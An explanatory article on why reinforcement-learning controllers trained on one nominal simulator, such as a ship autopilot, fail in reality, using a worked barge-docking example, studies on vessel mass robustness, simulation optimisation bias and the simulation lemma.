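# Why controllers trained in a single simulation fail in the real environment

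## What does it mean to train a controller in a single simulation?

A controller is a rule that turns what a machine observes into its next action. A ship's autopilot, for example, uses the ship's position, heading and speed to set the engine and the rudder angle. Engineers can write such a rule by hand or have a computer search for a good one by trial and error. The trials usually take place in a simulator, a program that calculates how the machine would respond to each action. The finished controller is then used on a real machine, which responds somewhat differently. Sometimes the difference is large enough to cause damage, as when a ship that always stopped short of the quay in simulation hits it in reality.

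### Control as a loop

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. For example, when a ship comes in to berth, the instruments might show the bow pointing slightly to the left of the berth and the ship still moving fast. The controller cuts the thrust and turns the rudder to starboard. A few seconds later the ship has slowed a little and swung slightly to the right, the instruments show the new state, and the controller chooses again. This cycle of observation, action and new state is a feedback loop. It corrects many errors that nobody foresaw, because if the ship swings too far, the next observation shows it and the controller can steer back, although it cannot recover the distance the ship has already covered.

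The way the state changes in response to an action is the system's dynamics. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, used a toy case small enough to write out in full. A point moves along a line towards a target, and at every step its velocity $v$ changes according to

$$v_i = v_{i-1} + a_i\,\theta_a - v_{i-1}\,\theta_v$$

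where $a_i$ is the throttle (between 0 and 1), $\theta_a$ fixes how strongly the throttle accelerates the point, and $\theta_v$ is the drag. The point has no reverse gear, so if it passes the target without slowing it has failed for good. Now suppose that it moves at velocity 5 and the controller shuts the throttle. With a drag of 0.01 the velocity on the next step is 4.95. With a drag of 1 the point stops at once. Ferguson and Law allowed both values, and everything between them. The state and the action are identical in the two cases and only the dynamics differ.

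The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Some versions add a distribution of starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that bears on the next state. A ship's state, for example, must include its speed as well as its position, because two ships at the same spot with different speeds will soon be in different places. Instruments often give only a partial or noisy view of the state, in which case the model is a *partially observable* MDP. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) starts from this more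 general version and notes that it reduces to an ordinary MDP when the sensors supply the full state without noise.

A controller's score in an MDP is its return, the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

$$J(\pi, \xi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls a policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $T$ is the number of steps. The symbol $\xi$ stands for the dynamics. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the list of physical parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays, that determine the transition rule. In the toy case the reward is 1 for reaching the target almost at rest and 0 otherwise, with a discount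 factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. A controller that gets there in 40 steps scores about 0.67, one that takes 80 steps scores about 0.45, and one that overshoots scores 0. Because $J$ depends on both $\pi$ and $\xi$, a controller's score is defined only for particular dynamics.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for raising $J$ by trial and error. Training typically begins with a controller that acts more or less at random. The algorithm runs the controller, records the states, actions and rewards, and makes actions that led to better results than expected more likely. It then repeats the process with the adjusted controller. Many of these algorithms use only the outcomes of trials, not the equations of motion, so whatever produces those outcomes determines the final controller.

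### Why the trials take place in a simulator

Training a controller takes a great many trials. After the toy case, Ferguson and Law moved on to a controller for a 1:12 scale model car and trained each candidate algorithm for 100 million steps. Assuming ten decisions a second, that is nearly four months of continuous driving. The simulated car still crashed occasionally, even after hundreds of millions of steps. Simulated crashes do no damage, but Muratore and colleagues point out that real experiments take up experts' time and wear out expensive equipment. A real ship could also damage the quay or injure people on it.

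Researchers have long used simulation to save time. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey developed controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, using artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly tests a population of controllers and lets the better ones reproduce with small mutations. One run for an obstacle-avoidance task needed a thousand evaluations, each with two twenty-second trials. This would have taken about eleven hours on the robot, but took about forty minutes on their workstation. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Simulators can also repeat an experiment exactly, which a physical robot cannot do.

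A simulator is an approximation. It combines physical models with numerical methods that advance the state in small increments of time, and it leaves out whatever its builders judged unimportant or thought would take too much computation. It also needs numerical values, such as a ship's mass, its drag coefficient and the delay between the engine order and the thrust. The nominal model is one complete choice of equations and values. Training a controller in a single simulation means running every trial on that model, so the controller trains with the same ship even over a hundred million steps.

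### Noise, ignorance and change

A single simulation can still contain plenty of variety. The ship can start from different places, gusts can push it about, and the instruments can give slightly wrong readings. All of this fits inside one MDP, because an MDP's transition rule is probabilistic. But a controller that has coped with a noisy simulator isn't necessarily ready for a reality that differs from the simulator, because two other kinds of uncertainty work differently.

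Random noise in a simulation takes a new value at every step, but its distribution stays fixed. Training with simulated gusts therefore produces a controller that handles gusts of that strength on the simulated ship. Adding noise is still useful. Jakobi and colleagues evolved thirty controllers for two tasks, with the simulated noise set to zero, to the level they had measured on a Khepera robot, or to double that level. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and marked out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the averages were 6.2 with no noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. For steering towards a lamp, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. Realistic noise scored highest on both tasks, though the marks were subjective and each average covers only five controllers, so the ordering is more reliable than the exact values.

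All thirty runs, though, used the same model of how the robot moves, with constants fitted to measurements of the real machine. The experiment is therefore evidence about how to set the noise around a carefully calibrated model, and much weaker evidence about a model with the wrong mass. Jakobi and colleagues suggested that extra noise might also mask a simulator's own deficiencies, but they described their support for this as inconclusive.

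A wrong mass is a case of uncertain dynamics, which are fixed in reality but not exactly known to the designer. A loaded ship's weight stays the same for the whole approach, but it may differ from the value in the simulator. Ferguson and Law explicitly distinguish uncertain dynamics from the common assumption of stochastic dynamics. In their toy case, the program picks the drag and the throttle response at the start of an episode and holds them until the end, so nothing is random once the point starts to move. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, generalize the idea by describing the designer's knowledge as a set of MDPs that includes the real environment, though the designer doesn't know which one it is.

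Errors caused by gusts partly cancel over the length of an approach because the gusts change direction, but an underestimated mass makes the ship slow down less than expected at every step, so the errors add up. A controller can therefore be very good at absorbing gusts and still leave no spare stopping distance for extra weight.

Dynamics can also change while the controller is in use. Ferguson and Law give the examples of the model car's battery voltage, which affects how the car responds, and the roughness of the floor. Aljalbout and colleagues add wear and temperature. A ship grows lighter as it burns fuel, and it may pass from deep water into shallow. A nominal model that was exactly right on the first day can therefore become inaccurate, which is a different problem from being wrong from the start. The distinction depends on the time scale, since a battery's voltage barely changes during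 a one-minute drive but changes considerably over an afternoon.

Training a controller in a single simulation can include any amount of noise. It includes neither of the other two, unless the designers built a change over time into the nominal model, in which case the controller trains on only that one pattern of change.

### What training maximises, and what matters

Write $\xi_{\text{nom}}$ for the nominal model and $\xi_{\text{real}}$ for the real dynamics. Training in a single simulation looks for

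$$\pi_{\text{sim}} = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \xi_{\text{nom}})$$

while the owner of the ship cares about

$$J(\pi_{\text{sim}}, \xi_{\text{real}}).$$

The first line does not include the real dynamics. If the simulated and real dynamics match, the two problems are the same. If they differ, the controller that performs best in simulation may do well or badly in reality, and further training can't show which, because every trial uses $\xi_{\text{nom}}$ again. This notation also implies that reality is one more setting of the same parameters, but a real ship may have properties that no setting reproduces.

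Roboticists have worried about this since the early 1990s. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), Brooks thought programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi and colleagues quoted him three years later in a paper with "reality gap" in its title. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) found that most evolutionary robotics experiments were still run in simulation. The phrase spread from that field to robot learning generally, and *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still has a section on where the gap comes from.

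Over those thirty years the phrase has picked up more than one meaning. Aljalbout and colleagues reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments, and call the resulting difference in a controller's scores the "performance gap". In *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018), on the other hand, "reality gap" means the difference in measured performance. Chen and colleagues use "sim-to-real gap" for the mismatch between environments in their introduction and for something else again in their formal definition. So it is worth fixing two quantities by formula. The sim-to-real gap of a controller is the difference between its scores in the two places:

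$$G(\pi) = \left|J(\pi, \xi_{\text{nom}}) - J(\pi, \xi_{\text{real}})\right|$$

This is what Aljalbout and colleagues mean by the performance gap. The real loss of performance compares the controller with the best that any controller could do in reality:

$$L(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \xi_{\text{real}}) - J(\pi, \xi_{\text{real}})$$

and this is the quantity to which Chen and colleagues formally attach the name "sim-to-real gap".

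The size of the gap does not determine the size of the loss. In Ferguson and Law's toy case, a controller that never opens the throttle leaves a point at rest where it started, whatever the drag. Its return is 0 in both the simulator and reality, so its gap is zero, but its loss is as large as possible. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising the gap. Their discussion makes clear that they want controllers that work, but a controller that does nothing would satisfy the formula taken literally. A controller can also have a large gap and no loss. Suppose a steady current opposes the ship in the real harbour but not in the simulator, and the reward penalises time. Every controller then scores lower in the harbour than in the simulator, but the trained one may still be the best available. Because the gap is defined as an absolute value, a controller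 that does better in reality than in simulation also has a gap.

The gap is far easier to measure than the loss. Measuring the gap requires running one controller in both the simulator and the real environment and scoring it the same way in each. Using the same scoring can be difficult, because a simulator can base its rewards on exact knowledge of every collision, while a real robot may have no sensor that provides this information. Measuring the loss requires knowing the best achievable score in the real environment, which nobody knows for any complex system. The nearest substitute is to compare the controller with another controller, or a human pilot, on the same real task.

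## How does a ship that is safe in its simulator come to collide?

A few lines of arithmetic about a simple, hypothetical barge show how a controller with a perfect record in simulation can still cause a collision. Only the barge's mass, 175,000 kg, comes from published work, *Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Autonomous Shipping* (Lesy, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024). Lesy, Anwar and Mercelis trained their controllers on a single simulated vessel of that mass and asked whether such a controller could still cope after a barge had taken on a large cargo.

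### The barge and the quay

The barge heads straight for a quay at 2 m/s, about 4 knots. Its engine can push backwards with at most 7,000 N, and there is no drag, wind or current. Dividing the force by the mass gives the deceleration at full reverse:

$$a = \frac{F}{m} = \frac{7{,}000}{175{,}000} = 0.04 \text{ m/s}^2$$

At that rate the barge needs 50 seconds to lose its 2 m/s. Its average speed over those 50 seconds is 1 m/s, so it stops in 50 m. For any starting speed $v$, the stopping distance is

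$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{m v^2}{2F}$$

A learning algorithm trains a controller on this barge. The reward falls slightly with each second of the approach and sharply if the barge touches the quay. After enough trials, the controller holds 2 m/s until the barge is 52 m from the quay, then orders full reverse. On every simulated approach, the barge stops 2 m from the quay, close enough for the crew to get lines ashore. Braking earlier and more gently to stop at the same spot would add half a second to the approach for every extra metre of braking distance, with no benefit in the simulator.

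Designers have a reason to reward speed even near a quay, where doing so may seem reckless. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vessel Navigation* (Lesy, Mercelis and Anwar, 2025) includes a speed term in its reward because without one the simulated vessel sometimes learned to avoid collisions by standing still forever.

Suppose the real barge carries cargo that raises its mass by 30%, to 227,500 kg. The same 7,000 N now slows it by only 0.031 m/s², and since the stopping distance is proportional to the mass, it needs 65 m instead of 50 m. The controller still brakes at 52 m. The speed at which the barge reaches the quay follows from the same equation of motion:

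$$v_{\text{quay}}^2 = 2^2 - 2 \times 0.0308 \times 52 = 0.8, \qquad v_{\text{quay}} \approx 0.9 \text{ m/s}$$

An energy calculation gives the same answer. The loaded barge starts with 455,000 joules of kinetic energy. The engine can remove 7,000 N × 52 m = 364,000 joules over the 52 m, and the quay absorbs the other 91,000.

If the real mass is $k$ times the nominal mass, the barge needs $50k$ metres, so it hits the quay whenever $50k$ is greater than 52, that is, whenever $k$ exceeds 1.04. Seven tonnes of cargo are enough to use up the whole margin. Above that point the speed at the quay is $2\sqrt{1 - 1.04/k}$, which climbs steeply at first:

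| Real mass ÷ nominal mass ($k$) | Stopping distance | Speed at the quay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50 m | stops 2 m short |
| 1.04 | 52 m | just touches |
| 1.10 | 55 m | 0.47 m/s |
| 1.30 | 65 m | 0.89 m/s |
| 1.50 | 75 m | 1.11 m/s |

If the barge's cargoes make every value of $k$ between 1 and 1.5 equally likely, the proportion of approaches that end in a collision is

$$\frac{1.5 - 1.04}{1.5 - 1} = 0.92$$

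So a controller that never collides in simulation collides 92% of the time in service. The 92% depends on the range of $k$, which is invented, like the barge. With $k$ spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, the figure would be 30%. The 92% is also an average over cargoes. The outcome for any particular cargo is fixed, so a barge that is 30% overweight will hit the quay on every attempt.

Leaving out drag makes the sums easy, but it isn't what causes the collision. If the total force that slows the barge is some function $F(v)$ of its speed, the stopping distance becomes

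$$d = m \int_0^{v_0} \frac{v}{F(v)}\, dv$$

where $v_0$ is the speed at which braking begins. This is still proportional to the mass. A controller trained with drag would simply learn to brake later, and if it again left itself 4% more than the stopping distance, 4% of extra mass would again use that up. A loaded hull does sit deeper in the water and so meets more resistance, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

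### Why feedback does not save it

The controller observes the barge's position and speed throughout, but by the time the error is clear, the engine is too weak to stop the barge in time. Ten seconds after braking begins, the loaded barge is moving at 1.69 m/s, whereas in the simulator it would have slowed to 1.60 m/s. It has 33.5 m left and needs 46.5 m to stop, so it will overrun by 13 m, the same overrun it was heading for when it started to brake. Stopping in time would have taken 8,750 N at the outset and now takes about 9,700 N, but the engine is already giving its maximum of 7,000 N.

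Control engineers call it saturation when an engine, rudder or motor has reached its limit and a stronger command has no further effect. Once the ship's engine is at full reverse, feedback can only make it brake less.

The controller could not have detected the extra mass any sooner. A barge coasting at a steady 2 m/s with no drag moves the same way whatever it weighs, so its position and speed contain no information about the cargo. A person on the quay might see that the hull was low in the water, but the controller can't observe this. The extra mass first affects the barge's motion when the engine starts to slow it, and by then the remaining distance is too short to stop in. A brief burst of reverse thrust farther out would have revealed the extra mass.

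People can be caught in the same way. In October 2024 the master of a Québec ferry, the *Radisson*, tried to transfer control of the engine from one station on the bridge to another. The transfer failed, but he did not realise this until he tried to slow down from about 10 knots, roughly 250 metres from a wharf, and the ferry struck it at 6.3 knots, according to The Maritime Executive's *Failed Control Transfer Caused Ferry to Hit Dock, Injuring Two*. As with the barge, the fault had no visible effect until the ship needed to slow down, although the ferry had no learned controller and no error in its estimated mass.

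An error in the other direction does no harm. If the real barge is 20% lighter than the simulated one, full reverse would stop it in 40 m. A controller that responds to speed can detect that the barge is slowing too quickly and reduce the thrust to 5,600 N, which is enough to stop it at the usual place. Feedback can therefore correct for a barge that is too light but not for one that is too heavy, even with the same controller and instruments.

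In open water, a small steering error is easy to correct. A barge that points 2° away from its intended course at 2 m/s drifts sideways by about 7 cm every second, or about 4 m in a minute. There is nothing nearby to hit, the rudder can push either way, and correcting 2° takes only a small part of the rudder's range. If the cargo makes the barge turn more sluggishly than it did in the simulator, the controller measures the remaining error and holds the rudder over for longer. The only effect is that the barge follows a slightly wavier track.

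In *Robust Path Following on Rivers Using Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Paulig and Okhrin (2023) tested this kind of recovery on a simulated 64-metre tanker. They placed the ship 20 or 50 m to one side of its path, pointing slightly the wrong way, in a straight canal with no current. A conventional controller, which sets the rudder from the course error and the rate of turn, brought it to within a metre of the path after 600 m. Their learned controller did about as well from 20 m but had trouble returning from 50 m. They thought this was probably because errors that large had been rare in its training.

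Paulig and Okhrin also changed the ship's dynamics after training. The learned controller had trained with the propeller turning four times a second, and they tested it along the whole lower and middle Rhine with the propeller turning five times a second. It still followed the path well. This test was also simulated, though with measured depths and currents, and it shows that a learned controller can cope with a 25% change in propeller speed when the task leaves it room to correct. Steering can still fail, as it did when the conventional controller ran aground on one upstream run against the strong current of the middle Rhine. Paulig and Okhrin attribute that failure to the controller's settings.

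### Changing the mass of a simulated ship

Lesy, Anwar and Mercelis carried out the nearest published equivalent of the barge experiment. Their 2024 simulator moves a vessel according to

$$a = \frac{u_{\text{thrust}}}{m}, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a\,\Delta t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + u_{\text{rudder}}\,R\,\Delta t$$

where $s$ is the speed, $\omega$ is the rate at which the heading changes, $u_{\text{thrust}}$ and $u_{\text{rudder}}$ are the controller's two commands, and $R$ is a constant called the turn rate. The vessel then advances along its heading at speed $s$. There is no drag, so the mass appears in one place only, just as it does for the barge. In these equations a heavy vessel also turns as readily as a light one, which is generous to the controller, because real cargo slows the turning as well.

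During training, the simulator generated random ports with walls, fixed obstacles and moving vessels, and picked a new start and goal for each episode. The controller navigated with a ranging sensor, which measures the distance to nearby objects. But it always steered the same ship, with a mass of 175,000 kg and a turn rate of 70.

Lesy and colleagues trained two algorithms. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns directly from the outcomes of its actions, and its objective includes a bonus for acting as randomly as it can while still collecting a high reward. MuZero also learns a model of how its environment responds and uses it to plan ahead. The two scored similarly on the training vessel. The researchers then changed either the vessel's mass or its turn rate, without further training.

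MuZero's return fell rapidly as the vessel grew heavier, while SAC's held steady up to larger masses before declining. Lesy and colleagues attribute this to SAC's randomness in training, which may have prepared it for actions that don't have their usual effect. Another possible explanation, which the experiment can't rule out, is that MuZero plans with a model it learned from a 175-tonne ship, so a change in mass makes its plans wrong as well as its learned responses. The experiment compared only one model-based algorithm with one model-free algorithm, so the results are better evidence about SAC and MuZero than about what makes a controller robust.

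Lighter vessels caused less trouble, and MuZero did better than SAC on them. The paper explains this using the first equation: with less mass, the same thrust produces more acceleration, so each command has more effect. This agrees with the barge example, where a lighter load leaves spare thrust. SAC still earned a decent return at ten times the nominal turn rate, but lowering the turn rate hurt more quickly because the vessel could no longer turn sharply when it had to.

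All of this took place in simulation, and the researchers reported the average return, not the collision rate. Return combines collisions with everything else in the reward, so a falling curve shows that heavier ships did worse but not how many collided.

Lesy and colleagues counted collisions in their 2025 study. They added drag to the equations and used offline learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded data without trying out actions itself. The recordings came from an SAC controller trained on the usual 175,000 kg vessel. One of the offline algorithms, behaviour cloning, imitates the recorded actions. The other, conservative Q-learning, estimates how much reward each action will bring and lowers its estimates for actions that are missing from the data. An approach succeeded if the vessel reached its goal within 1,000 time steps, or 100 seconds, without hitting anything.

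Extra mass reduced the success rate more than any other change, for all three controllers. Collisions with fixed obstacles rose noticeably because a heavier vessel could not slow down or stop in time, which is the barge's failure in a more realistic setting. Collisions with moving vessels stayed roughly level. Some heavy vessels hit nothing but failed because they were too slow to arrive in time. The controller's thrust command ran from 0 to 1, apparently with no reverse, so once it had cut the engine, only drag could slow the vessel, which is another case of saturation, at the lower end of the command.

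The offline controllers were about as robust to changes in mass as the original, which the paper presents as good news for offline learning. This is hardly surprising for behaviour cloning, because the cloned controller reproduced the original's actions almost exactly. On the vessel they had trained for, the original controller succeeded in 66.3% of episodes, behaviour cloning in 70.6% and conservative Q-learning in 68.4%. All three failed in about a third of approaches, so they were unsafe even before cargo changed the ship's mass.

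Two findings from 2024 were reversed in the 2025 study. Lighter vessels collided more often in 2025 because they picked up speed too quickly for the controller to manage. A higher turn rate caused collisions through oversteering, while a lower one did little harm. The later study included drag, used a separate planner to set waypoints for the controller, and measured success differently. Any of these changes could explain the reversals. Only the result for heavier ships held in both studies.

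Extra mass doesn't always cause failure, though. In *Learning to Dock* (2025), Chang, Vivekanadan and colleagues trained controllers to guide a small underwater vehicle with eight thrusters into an open box 70 cm wide, starting at most a couple of metres in front of it. One controller was trained without a payload. With 3.5 kg attached to the vehicle, its position error was about the same as that of controllers trained with payloads. With 7 kg, it did slightly worse than the best of them, but the researchers still judged it highly effective. All the tests were in simulation, with 20 trials per condition, and they measured distance and angle but not how hard the vehicle touched the dock.

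Chang and colleagues suggest that the payload barely changes which action is best in a given position. For the barge, the payload changes it completely. At 60 m from the quay and 2 m/s, an empty barge should carry on at full speed, while one that is 30% heavier should have been in full reverse for the past 5 m. An error in the mass matters most when it changes where the ship must act and the ship can't make up for acting late by acting harder.

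### Has it happened to a real ship?

Investigators do not appear to have traced any documented collision of a real vessel to a controller trained in simulation. Uncrewed vessels have been in collisions, but the published causes are different.

During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one autonomous boat stalled and another ran into its side and vaulted over its deck (The Japan Times, 2025). StratNews Global, drawing on Reuters, attributes the accident to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Neither account mentions a controller misjudging the boat's dynamics.

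In August 2024 a 45-foot recreational boat hit a small research vessel on Lake Erie. The research vessel was holding its position automatically while a pilot on shore loosely monitored it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the research vessel was too hard to see and the monitoring inadequate, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* adds that the pilot had the navigational cameras off and that only about a foot of the hull stood above the water, in three-foot waves. A better estimate of the vessel's mass would not have prevented the collision.

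The lack of a documented collision is weak evidence that such controllers are safe, because few ships have used them. According to Lesy and colleagues' 2025 paper, most autonomy systems on inland waterways only partly automate steering and propulsion, and a human operator still plans the route and avoids obstacles. So far, most of the evidence from real water comes from field trials with small boats.

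## Why does a controller optimised for one simulation have so little tolerance for error?

A controller optimised for one simulation can fail even when the model is only slightly wrong, as the barge's did once the real mass was more than 4% above the simulated mass. Four mechanisms help to explain this. Training removes any safety margin that reduces reward, and it favours controllers that score higher in the simulator than they would in reality. Small errors in the dynamics can also add up over time, and a single simulator doesn't determine which of many possible environments the controller will operate in. Not every controller is subject to all four, and control engineers have known since the 1970s of one kind of optimal controller with a wide tolerance for error.

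### Margins that cost reward

Let $x$ be the spare distance, in metres, that a controller leaves beyond what the simulated ship needs to stop. Each spare metre costs a little reward $c$, because the approach takes longer, and a collision costs a large penalty $C$. The simulated score is then roughly

$$J_{\text{sim}}(x) = \begin{cases} -c\,x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -C & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

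The best choice is $x = 0$, right at the edge of failure, however large the collision penalty $C$ is, because a controller that stops exactly at the limit never collides in the simulator. In practice, training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and many algorithms also try random actions, some of which end in collisions, so the finished controller usually keeps a little space. Simulated noise also produces a margin, but only as wide as that noise requires.

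Now suppose that the real ship needs $e$ more metres than the simulated one, and that the designer can put a probability density $f(e)$ on that error. The expected score becomes $-c\,x - C \cdot P(e > x)$, and where the best margin lies inside the range of possible errors, it satisfies

$$c = C f(x)$$

An extra metre of margin is worthwhile if the collisions it prevents are worse than the delay it adds. Across the barge's cargoes, $e$ is spread evenly between 0 and 25 m, so each extra metre prevents a collision on 4% of approaches and adds half a second to every approach. If a collision is worse than a delay of 12.5 seconds, the controller should keep the full 25 m. Training in a single simulation gives a margin near zero because its objective does not include $f$.

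This mechanism needs a sudden drop in the score beside the best simulated behaviour. Where the score falls away smoothly, a small error costs very little. If a controller has some setting $z$ and the best value of it is $z^*$, the score near the top is approximately

$$J(z) \approx J(z^*) - \tfrac{1}{2} h\,(z - z^*)^2$$

where $h$ measures how sharply the peak curves. Halving the error in $z$ cuts the loss to a quarter, so a setting that is 2% off costs a hundredth as much as one that is 20% off. The barge has no such slope to slide down, because the quay is either in the way or not.

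Muratore and colleagues found a trade-off between performance and margin for error in simulated tests of two laboratory devices, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. They compared a controller trained on the nominal model with one trained by a method that concentrates on the hardest of many simulated versions. The second controller performed somewhat worse near the nominal settings but better in difficult conditions such as low friction. When the researchers changed the radius of a small gear in the motor, however, all the controllers performed equally well.

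### Why the best simulated score is too high

An optimiser compares controllers by their simulated scores, and those scores contain errors. Suppose that controller $i$ would score $J_i$ in reality and scores $\hat{J}_i$ in the simulator. Suppose also that the simulator has no general tendency to flatter or underrate any particular controller, so that the average of $\hat{J}_i$ over all the ways the simulator might be wrong is $J_i$. The highest simulated score is at least as high as any one of the scores:

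$$\max_j \hat{J}_j \ge \hat{J}_i$$

Taking averages on both sides gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_j \hat{J}_j] \ge J_i$. This holds for every controller, including the one that is really the best, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j \hat{J}_j\right] \ge \max_i \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{J}_i\right] = \max_i J_i$$

On average, then, the winner's simulated score is at least as high as the best real score any of the controllers could achieve. The winner's real score can't be higher than that best real score, and is often lower.

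For example, suppose that every controller would score 0 in reality, and that the simulator's score for each one is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. The better of two controllers scores +1 in simulation unless both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For the best of $n$ controllers the average is $1 - 2^{1-n}$, which is 0.998 for ten, even though the chosen controller would still score 0 in reality.

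Controllers differ in real quality, so selecting the one with the best simulated score usually does some good. If the simulator's errors vary as much as the real scores do, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of the winner's apparent lead over a typical controller is real. The bias also depends on the errors differing between controllers, because overrating every controller by the same amount doesn't change which one scores highest.

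Statisticians usually deal with this problem by testing the winner again on fresh data. More trials in the same simulator don't help here, because they reproduce the same error.

Muratore and colleagues call the excess the simulation optimisation bias. They trace the idea to Hobbs and Hepenstal, who proved in 1989 that errors in the coefficients of a linear optimisation problem make its solution look too good. Muratore and colleagues define the bias for a controller trained on $n$ randomly drawn simulated environments, and show that on average it never grows as $n$ rises. It is therefore largest when the controller is trained in a single simulation ($n = 1$).

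Their illustration is a person sitting in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who can only adjust how far the spring extends and wants to fly as low as possible. The height of the flight is

$$h = \frac{s\,(z - z_0)^2}{2mg}$$

where $z$ is the chosen extension and $m$ is the mass, while the stiffness $s$, the spring's initial extension $z_0$ and the gravity $g$ depend on the planet. A simulation of Mars has a perfect solution, which is to set $z$ equal to the Martian $z_0$ and not take off at all. A simulation of Venus also has a perfect solution, but a different one. Whichever planet the designer simulates, the predicted height is zero, although no single setting achieves zero on both. Even with 30 randomly chosen planets in the training set, the bias was about 0.9 m in their example.

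Muratore and colleagues also tested their controllers on the real devices. Those trained on the manufacturer's nominal values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they succeeded in only two trials with the ball, out of forty for each controller, and in none of the ten with the pole. Controllers trained on varied simulations mostly worked, so the tasks were possible. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from selecting controllers for their simulated score. The researchers suspected that the friction was wrong in one model and that a worn plastic gear, which neither simulation included, affected the cart, and errors like these could also defeat a controller that hadn't been selected for its score.

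### A robot that slid along walls

A simulator's errors often follow a pattern that a learning algorithm can exploit. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) documents a case in Habitat, a simulator in which robots learn to navigate buildings. When a simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall instead of stopping, as happens in many video games. Over 500 million training steps, the controllers learned to use walls as guide rails and to cut corners by sliding around them. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line went through a wall, so some routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route.

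The real robot had bump sensors that made it stop on contact. The researchers scanned a laboratory containing tall cardboard obstacles, built a replica in Habitat, and ran nine controllers a total of 405 times in each. Nearly all the controllers succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. After the researchers turned sliding off in the test simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. They had tried 22 combinations of sliding and simulated motor noise and chosen the one with the highest correlation on the same nine controllers, so by the argument above, 0.844 is probably somewhat too high as well.

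Kadian and colleagues write that controllers which rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their own figures are more mixed. They scored routes from 0 to 1, rewarding both arrival and a short path. In a large set of simulated homes, the three controllers trained with sliding averaged 0.61 with sliding on and 0.34 with it off. The six trained without sliding fell less, from 0.63 to 0.46. On the real robot, however, the sliding group averaged 0.61 and the other group 0.55. The comparison is rough, since the two groups also trained with different amounts of motor noise and the laboratory was much less cluttered than a home. The results are good evidence that sliding widened the gap by inflating simulated scores, but much weaker evidence that it added to the loss by making the real robot perform worse.

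Researchers still cite the case as a warning. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) mention it in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, which describes a four-legged robot that searched a university building for objects such as a fridge or a whiteboard marker. The robot succeeded in 45.5% of 66 trials, against a reported 53.9% in simulation. Its software combined general-purpose vision models with fixed rules for choosing where to look, and was not fine-tuned for the setting, so the difference probably owes little to exploitation. Chua and colleagues point to glass walls that the sensors missed, areas that were off limits, small targets and a short depth range. With so few trials, the difference could also be chance.

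### How errors accumulate

Even a controller that exploits nothing has to act many times in a row, and each action starts from the state that the last one left behind. The simulation lemma puts a limit on how far the real score can drift from the simulated one as a result. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its constants as follows, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a task with no fixed end:

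$$G(\pi) \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $G(\pi)$ is the sim-to-real gap of any controller $\pi$, and $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward for a single step. The transition error $\epsilon_T$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each possible next state (the L1 norm), taken at the current state where this sum is largest. If the real ship has a 0.005 probability of moving to a state that has zero probability in the simulator, then the simulated probability is 0.005 too low for that state and 0.005 too high in total for the others, so $\epsilon_T$ is 0.01.

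With a discount factor of 0.99 and no error in the rewards, an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.01 gives

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 49.5$$

The highest possible score is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so an error of half a percent per step could account for almost half of it. At each step, the two environments diverge with a probability of at most 0.005. When they diverge, the controller can lose everything it would have earned from then on, which is at most 100. Discounting leaves the equivalent of about 100 steps that count. The product of these three numbers is 50, and the formula's factor $\gamma$ reduces it to 49.5 because a wrong transition affects rewards only from the following step.

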